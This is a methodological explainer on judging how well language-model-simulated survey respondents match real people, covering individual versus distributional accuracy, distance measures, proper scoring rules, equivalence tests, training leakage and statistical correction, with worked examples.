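Someone acting on a prediction about one person needs that prediction to be right, whether or not the predictions as a whole match the population's distribution. Suppose 70% of an assistant's users want short summaries and 30% want long ones, and the assistant can't tell which users want which. Choosing at random in those proportions would match the overall distribution, but it would disappoint more users than giving everyone short summaries.

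Filling in a respondent's missing answers can be a task of the same kind. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) has models predict missing details from an incomplete profile, and tests this separately from generating whole synthetic datasets. If a health service wants to know which of its patients who skipped a question probably need an interpreter, it should use the most accurate prediction for each patient.

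But filling gaps in this way can distort the totals. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people skip a question, and 70% of the other 800 choose A. If the people who skipped it hold the same views as the rest, A's true share is 70%. Giving all 200 the most common answer raises the estimate to 76%, while drawing their answers at random in the observed proportions keeps it at about 70%.

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that adding voter records, people's other attitudes, step-by-step reasoning or a better model did not reliably make the filled-in answers more accurate. Predicting answers to new questions may be harder still. *Necessary for What?* (2026) warns that people's earlier answers may be less informative for new questions, so predictions would rely more on demographic labels.

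Even when individual accuracy is the right target, a constant predictor harms the minority because it is wrong about every member. The assistant that writes only short summaries is right for 70% of its users, but wrong for everyone who wants a long one.

The errors can also be more common in one demographic group than in another. Suppose 80% of users belong to a large group in which 80% want short summaries, and the other 20% belong to a small group in which 30% do. Short summaries are right for 70% of users overall, but for only 30% of the small group. In an actual test on 340 people's attitudes to vaccines, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that every model was less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats.

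Matching the distribution does not protect these people either. A caterer might have 1,000 guests, 50 of whom have a serious food allergy. Predicting "no allergy" for everyone is 95% accurate and misses all 50. Picking 50 guests at random for special meals matches the true number of allergies and is still about 90% accurate, but only two or three of those guests would be allergic. Shuffling predictions among people leaves the distribution unchanged, so a distributional score can't detect that the meals went to the wrong guests. To get the meals to the right guests, the caterer needs individual fidelity or should ask the guests directly.

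### Which claims each score can support

Unless individual accuracy is close to 100%, neither individual accuracy nor a match with the overall distribution implies the other. A review, *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), cites work on the Eurobarometer, a European opinion survey, in which some models reproduced overall and subgroup patterns despite limited agreement with individuals. In the vaccine study, some changes to the prompt raised agreement with individuals but worsened the match with the distribution. In the data that Ahn, Mao and Lee analysed, fine-tuning restored the spread of answers but made individual predictions worse.

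What a researcher has to match therefore depends on the claim.

| Claim | What the simulation has to match |
|---|---|
| 60% of the public would choose A | The overall response distribution |
| A default would raise the share choosing A by 20 points | The distributions with and without the default |
| Renters choose A more often than owners | The distribution within each group |
| People who choose A also tend to choose C | How often the two answers occur together |
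| One person in ten would change their answer within a month | How consistently people answer when asked again |
| This user would choose A | The individual's answer, more often than the majority baseline does |

A small total variation distance on each question supports only claims about the public as a whole, while individual accuracy supports only claims about a particular user. If mistakes about a user would have serious consequences, the evaluator also needs to know how accurate the model is for users who don't choose the most common answer.

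## How should an evaluator test for distributional fidelity?

An evaluator tests distributional fidelity by measuring how far the simulated response distribution is from the human one and judging whether the gap is small enough for the intended use. The evaluator first specifies that use, the population, and the questions, then collects repeated answers from the model. The evaluator then compares the distributions, compares effects between conditions, and checks subgroups and correlations. Finally, the evaluator repeats the test on questions the model cannot have seen.

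### Deciding before the results arrive

The intended use of a simulation determines what it has to match, and how closely. For example, an employer may want to know how many more staff would join a pension plan if it enrolled them by default. The simulation then has to match the difference between the share who join when enrolled by default and the share who join when they have to sign up. If the employer can afford a forecast that is wrong by 10 percentage points, the evaluator should record 10 points as the largest acceptable error before seeing any simulated answers. The evaluator should also fix the population, questions, model, prompt and temperature in advance.

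*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) shows how much these choices can change the result. Cummins simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic detail, and how many questions the model saw at once. The people had filled in one questionnaire on belief in a just world and another on gut feelings about African Americans and European Americans. Their scores on the two correlated at 0.26, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. With everything else unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 gave 0.00 and 1.5 gave −0.18.

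With this much variation, a researcher who tries many set-ups and reports the best one will nearly always report a success. Cummins repeatedly split the human sample in two and used one half's correlation to predict the other's. In 99.7% of the splits, at least one simulation predicted it better than the human half did, although on average fewer than half of the simulations did so. The most successful set-up gave the model no demographic information, so it can hardly have worked by simulating those particular people. Cummins also re-ran part of Argyle and colleagues' study in 66 alternative ways, and the agreement between human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

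Researchers can still tune a simulation if they do it on other data. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, the team chose the model, prompt and temperature using earlier rounds of a survey, then froze them before the new round began.

### Drawing repeated answers

One answer per persona at temperature zero does not show how likely the model considered each possible answer. The evaluator should read those probabilities directly or, if the service does not return them, ask each persona the same question several times at temperature 1. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70% for each of 200 personas. The simulated share choosing A typically differs from 70% by about 3 percentage points through chance alone if each persona is sampled once, and by about 1 point if each is sampled ten times.

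Repeated answers also help researchers correct a simulation. In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) trained a separate model to predict human answers from a language model's answers. In an artificial test, they made the correct prediction depend on the spread of the answers as well as their average. The trained model's error was 0.077 when it received eight separate answers, 0.148 when it received only their average, and 0.330 when it received a single answer.

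Agreement between repeated runs is not evidence that a model's distribution matches people's. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports that, for a survey of security experts, models gave consistent distributions across runs, but these differed from the experts' own.

Some calls to the model produce a refusal or nonsense. In Cummins's study, the share of simulated people with complete answers ranged from 21% to 100%, depending on the set-up. An evaluator who silently drops the failures may be scoring an unrepresentative subset of the simulated people.

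### Measuring the distance

Total variation distance is the simplest measure for answers in unordered categories, such as a choice of party. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real shares for each answer. This equals the smallest share of simulated people whose answers would have to change for the distributions to match. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) explains that it is also the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. At a distance of 0.1, the simulated share for any answer or combination of answers is off by at most 10 percentage points.

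Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the human shares $h_i$ and the simulated shares $s_i$ with the average of the two, $m_i = (h_i + s_i)/2$:

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i \log_2\frac{h_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i s_i \log_2\frac{s_i}{m_i}.$$

Like total variation distance, Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the order of the answers, but it gives more weight to rare answers that go missing. If 2% of people choose B and no simulated person does, the total variation distance is 0.02 and the divergence is 0.010. If 50% of people choose B and 48% of simulated people do, the total variation distance is again 0.02, but the divergence is only 0.0003. Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore useful when the evaluator worries that a simulation leaves out small minorities.

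For ordered scales, the size of each error matters too. Predicting "agree" for someone who strongly agrees is a smaller mistake than predicting "strongly disagree". Wasserstein distance accounts for this by measuring how many scale points the answers have to move on average. If $H_k$ and $S_k$ are the shares of real and simulated people who answered $k$ or lower, then

$$W = \sum_k |H_k - S_k|.$$

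Suppose half of the people answer 3 on a five-point scale and half answer 4. Simulation X moves a fifth of the group from 4 to 5, and simulation Y moves a fifth from 4 to 1.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | | | |
| Simulation X | 0% | 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Simulation Y | 20% | 0% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

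Only the Wasserstein distance distinguishes the two. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out that total variation is the special case of Wasserstein distance in which any two different answers are equally far apart. Dividing $W$ by the length of the scale (here 4) puts it between 0 and 1, so evaluators can compare questions with different scales.

Researchers often choose the measure by the type of question. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), for example, uses Jensen–Shannon for gender and Wasserstein for age and income. Reports should name the exact version of the measure. As *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) notes, the Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, so simulation X could score 0.12 on the divergence and 0.34 on the distance. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) combines Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon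 distances into one equally weighted score, but a reader can't tell from a combined score which kind of error produced it.

A simulation can closely match the human distribution and still get the most popular answer wrong. *RADIUS* (Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) describes a question on which people split 53% to 46% and simulated people 45% to 54%, with a few choosing a third answer. The total variation distance was only 0.08, even though the top two answers had switched places. *RADIUS* therefore also checks whether the simulation identifies the most popular answer, and accepts the runner-up if the human sample is too small to separate the two. On questions from the General Social Survey, a simple statistical baseline had a smaller average distance than the best personas (0.25 against 0.31, a difference that could be due to chance), but it identified the most popular answer on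 only 45% of questions, compared with 70% for those personas.

An evaluator who checks only how the answers rank by popularity can miss large errors in their shares. Łajewska and colleagues note that splits of 51–49 and 99–1 have the same ranking.

### Scoring the probabilities

An evaluator who wants to score individual predictions can replace accuracy with the Brier score or log loss, neither of which rewards exaggeration. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of A and the outcome, which is 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise. Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. Lower is better for both.

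If a share $p$ of people choose A and the model gives everyone a probability $q$ of choosing it, the average Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when $q = p$. The model therefore gets its best score by giving the true share. The same is true of log loss. The table shows the scores when $p$ is 0.7.

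| Forecast for A | Accuracy of the most likely answer | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 70% | 0.30 | infinite |

Statisticians call a score strictly proper if only the true probabilities achieve the best expected result. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) applies this definition to simulated people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that accuracy is not strictly proper. All three forecasts in the table have the same accuracy, although only one gives the true probabilities.

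Log loss becomes infinite if even one person gives an answer that was assigned a probability of zero. This penalty is fair if the zero came from the model itself. But if the evaluator estimated the probabilities from 20 draws, the answer may be missing by chance. The Brier score is safer in that case because a single prediction can add at most 1.

An evaluator can estimate the Brier score without the model's probabilities. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) shows that two independent draws per person are enough for an unbiased estimate. With two options, the estimate is the share of people for whom both draws are wrong. If 70% of people choose A, that share is 30% under the constant predictor and 21% under the faithful sampler. Scoring only one draw per person would again favor the constant predictor, because the Brier score of a single yes-or-no answer is the error rate.

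Proper scores can still rank imperfect models differently. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast real events using five different proper scores. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, but the probabilities from the model trained on the log score best matched how often events happened.

A model can have a good Brier score and still predict the wrong distribution, so an evaluator also needs to compare distributions. Suppose a model assigns A a probability of 1 for the 70% of people who choose it and 0.4 for everyone else. Its Brier score is 0.05, far better than the 0.21 of a model that assigns everyone 0.7. But its predicted share for A is 82%, which is 12 points too high. It scores better because it distinguishes people who choose A from those who don't, and this improves the score more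 than the overestimate worsens it.

### How far apart are two samples of people?

Even a second sample of real people would not match the first exactly. The human-to-human floor is the distance one should expect from this sampling noise. For a choice between two options and two samples of $n$ people,

$$\text{expected difference} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If 70% of a population would choose an answer, the shares choosing it in two random samples of 100 people will differ by about 5 percentage points on average. With 1,000 people in each sample, the average difference is about 1.6 points. More answer options increase the distance expected by chance. If five answers are equally popular, two samples of 100 people have an average total variation distance of about 0.11. A simulation at that distance from a 100-person survey might be nearly perfect, but the same distance from a survey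 of 10,000 people would be a real error.

When the true shares are unknown, the evaluator can estimate the floor by repeatedly splitting the human sample at random and measuring the distance between the halves. Cummins did this 2,000 times for each questionnaire, after rescaling the scores. For the questionnaire on belief in a just world, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.05 between the halves and 0.19 for the 251 simulations with enough usable answers. For the one on gut feelings, the figures were 0.03 and 0.07.

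Halving the sample makes the floor too high because smaller samples are noisier. *GEMCo* (2026), a study of artificial counselling conversations, shows how to avoid this. It compared 86 artificial conversations with all 124 real ones, but each half of the real data had only 62. *GEMCo* therefore also drew random samples of 86 and 124 from the real conversations, with replacement, and measured the distances between the samples.

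The same idea applies to other measures. In the study of new survey questions, the questions were ranked by the gap between conservatives and liberals, and the rankings from two halves of the human sample had a correlation of only 0.35. The simulation's correlation of 0.08 was poor, but a second group of people would not have come close to 1 either.

### Two models and a default

Suppose the employer recruits 400 people. It asks 200 of them about a pension plan that enrols them by default, and the other 200 about one they have to join themselves. In the first group 62% choose the plan, and in the second 48% do. The evaluator then tests two models, neither of which has any information about individuals, and samples each enough times to make the noise in the share choosing the plan negligible.

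| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the plan when it is the default | 62% | 95% | 60% |
| Choose the plan when it is not | 48% | 93% | 47% |
| Effect of the default (points) | 14 | 2 | 13 |
| Individual accuracy of a single draw | | 54.5% | 51.3% |
| Average total variation distance | | 0.39 | 0.015 |
| Brier score | | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Model A predicts individuals more accurately by about three points, but model B does better on every other measure. A second sample of people would differ from the first by about 0.04 on average. Model A differs from the first sample by roughly ten times that much, while model B's difference is within sampling noise.

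The 95% confidence interval for the human effect is about 4 to 24 points. Model A's effect of 2 points is below that range, and if the employer relied on Model A, they would wrongly conclude that changing the default hardly matters.

At temperature zero, model B would assign everyone their group's majority answer. Its accuracy would increase to 57%, above model A's 55%, but its estimated effect would rise from 13 to 100 points.

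### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Finding no statistically significant difference between simulated and human data does not show that the two match, though evaluators commonly treat it that way. The sample may be too small to detect a difference. *SCOOTER* (2025) quotes the statisticians' rule that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and applies it to studies of altered images.

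An evaluator could make almost any simulation pass by testing it on very few people, because even large differences would not be statistically significant. If seven of ten people choose A and a model predicts A for all ten, the difference is not significant (the p-value of an exact test is 0.21). In the pension example, even the 12-point gap between model A's effect and the human effect would not be significant with 100 people per group instead of 200.

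With large samples, by contrast, a significance test can detect differences too small to matter to most users. If there are 10,000 people on each side, a difference between 70% and 72% is clearly significant. Łajewska and colleagues compared 1,000 simulated people with survey samples that were often larger, and the simulations passed a significance test on at most 3% of questions in each survey.

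An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that the simulation matches the human data. The evaluator chooses a margin in advance, the largest acceptable error, and declares a match only if the data rule out anything larger. In the usual version, two one-sided tests, the 90% confidence interval for the error must lie entirely inside the margin.

For model B, the error in the effect is 13 − 14 = −1 point, with a 90% interval from about −9 to 7. The whole interval lies within the employer's margin of 10 points, so model B passes. Model A's error is −12 points, with an interval from about −20 to −4, so it fails. If the employer had needed a margin of 5 points, model B would have failed too. Its true error could still be within 5 points, but 200 people per condition are too few to establish that.

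Equivalence tests need large human samples. With 200 people per condition and a margin of 10 points, even a simulation with exactly the right effect would pass only about 30% of the time, so model B's pass was somewhat lucky. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 415 people per condition, or about 1,700 with a margin of 5 points. *AltRA-Test* (2026) similarly reports that, for language models that label data, an equivalence test needed substantially more items than a test of whether the model is at least nearly as good as people.

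The same work shows that a model can fail an equivalence test by outperforming people. A model that labelled data more reliably than the human annotators passed the ordinary test in 98% of simulated trials, but passed the equivalence test in only 3%. A simulation of people should have to pass the stricter equivalence test, because a model that chooses more rationally than the people it simulates misrepresents them.

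The equivalence margin should come from the intended use, as *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) argues, and it should be in the original units, such as percentage points. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets it as a fraction of the variability between people, which helps when no practical threshold exists. The margin should be set before the results are seen, because one chosen afterward can be picked to fit them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins calculated from its data, but uses them only to state which effects it can rule out, not to claim equivalence.

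Evaluators need one more check when the human effect is small. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* compares every simulation with a "zero reference", an imaginary simulation in which the treatment has no effect. In the pension example, the zero reference has an error of −14 points and fails. If the default had raised enrolment by only 1 point, with the same uncertainty, a simulation that ignored the default would have passed, so passing would not be evidence that the model responds to defaults as people do.

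### Subgroups and correlations

Errors about different groups can cancel in the overall distribution, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison within each group that matters to the use. The difference expected from chance alone grows quickly as groups get smaller. If the true share is 70%, two samples of 350 people differ by about 3 points on average, and two samples of 15 differ by about 13. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), whose groups vary in size by about this much, accounts for this with a bootstrap. It redraws each group's human answers at random 1,000 times, recalculates their distance from the model's distribution after each draw, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

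The evaluator should name the groups in advance, because a test that wrongly fails a good simulation 5% of the time will produce, on average, one false failure across 20 groups. The evaluator should also check treatment effects within each group, because a treatment that raises enrolment among young staff and lowers it among older staff can have an average effect of zero.

To check correlations, the evaluator has to keep each simulated person's answers together and compare the correlation between every pair of questions with the human data. This reveals the correlations that an aggregate sampler gets wrong. Cummins's results suggest that no other check can replace this one. The set-ups that ranked people most accurately on belief in a just world were, if anything, slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the two questionnaires. Those that best matched the distribution of one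 questionnaire were no better than others at matching the distribution of the second.

An evaluator can use a classifier to check for many kinds of difference at once. *Plausible but Not Valid* trains two standard statistical models to tell real respondents from simulated ones by their answers, then tests them on respondents not used in training. If the classifiers do no better than chance, they have found no pattern that distinguishes the two groups. If they do better, the evaluator still has to find out which patterns they used and whether those patterns matter for the simulation's intended use.

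### Questions the model cannot have seen

A model trained on a survey's published results can reproduce them even if it can't predict new ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls this training leakage and notes that researchers rarely check for it. Only one of the 53 studies in Anthis and colleagues' review compared the model's predictions with human predictions on new scenarios.

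The cleanest test is to record the predictions before the human answers exist. In July 2026, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions that the Baltimore Area Survey was about to ask. Each simulated person was based on a real participant's answers to 258 questions from the year before. The survey then collected answers from 1,161 residents.

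The predictions preserved the order of the average answers and several group differences, and neither result depended on reused questions. Dropping the ten questions that had appeared two years earlier raised the correlation between predicted and actual average answers from 0.71 to 0.80.

The simulated distributions were much less accurate. They differed significantly from the human ones on 20 of the 22 questions, some by a wide margin. The simulation had 85% of residents walking a few times a week, but the true share was 16%. It also overestimated how well residents knew the city. It predicted that 4% would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but 56% knew nothing about it.

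An evaluator who can't wait for a new survey can write new questions and put them to a small human sample, or use a model whose training data are public. Hullman and colleagues describe another option for experiments that vary in a few known ways, such as the number of players in a game and the money at stake. The researcher lists every possible version, picks some at random, and collects human answers to those. Because the selection is random, the model's accuracy on it is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, though not of its accuracy outside the list. This holds even if the model has memorised some of the versions.

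### Validating a simulation or correcting it

A simulation that passes all these tests has matched people on the questions tested. Using it for a different question, without human answers, requires assuming that the match will carry over. Hullman and colleagues use the term "heuristic validation" for showing that simulated and human answers agree in one setting, then treating them as interchangeable in a related one.

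The evidence for such a step is often weak. Some researchers check only whether the simulation reproduces the direction and statistical significance of known effects. Hullman and colleagues cite the published version of Cui, Li and Zhou's study, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 experiments. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A model that produces an effect in nearly every case would score well on the first measure.

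Even a highly accurate model can produce biased estimates if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. Suppose Democrats give $2 more than Republicans to some cause, and a model overstates Democrats' donations by $1 and understates Republicans' by $1. The average error is zero, but the estimated gap is $4, twice the true gap. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Egami and others in which labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate off by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

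For research that is meant to confirm a hypothesis, they recommend statistical calibration, which uses human answers from a random part of the sample to correct the simulation's total, as Krsteski and colleagues' rectification does. In a common version, called prediction-powered inference, the estimate of an average is

$$\text{human average} - \lambda \times (\text{simulated average, same people} - \text{simulated average, large sample}).$$

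The researcher sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose 70% of 100 people choose A. The simulation predicts 80% for those people and 77% for 10,000 others from the same population, which suggests that the survey happened to include slightly too many people inclined towards A. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the corrected estimate is 70 − 0.5 × 3 = 68.5%. The simulation's error of 10 points cancels out because it affects both simulated averages equally.

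This method stays valid even if the model is badly biased, but how much it helps depends on the model's individual fidelity. A constant predictor gives the same average for both groups, so the bracket is zero and the researcher is left with the human survey alone. If the predictions have a correlation of $r$ with people's actual answers and the simulated sample is very large, $n$ human answers can give as much precision as up to $n/(1-r^2)$ answers would without the model. For 100 people, that is about 114 answers at a correlation of 0.35 and 104 at 0.2, roughly the correlation that Peng and colleagues' digital twins achieved.

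Gains in practice have been of this size. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and others added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones in a study of moral dilemmas, and that the result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues found gains of up to 14%. A researcher who has paid for enough human answers to estimate the correction may not need the simulated ones.

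Uncorrected simulations are still useful for exploratory work, such as choosing which of many experiments to run with people. Mistakes do less harm there because the final result comes from human data. But social scientists often look for small effects, so even a slight bias in the simulation can lead them to pursue effects that do not exist.

### What to report

Small changes to a simulation can alter its results, so readers need to know exactly what the evaluator ran. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built software that automatically records each simulated participant's settings, the full text the model saw, its raw output and the answer extracted from it. An evaluation should report:

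- the intended use, the acceptable margin of error, and when the evaluator fixed them
- who the human participants were, how many took part, and when they answered
- the model version, prompt, persona, temperature and number of draws, with the share of unusable answers and the number of set-ups tried
- the human and simulated shares for every answer, with the distance between them and the human-to-human floor
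- each effect in its original units, the confidence interval for its error, and whether a simulation with no effect would also pass
- the results for subgroups, with their sizes, and for correlations between questions
- individual accuracy next to the majority or item-mean baseline, with a Brier score or log loss
- which questions the model could have seen during training
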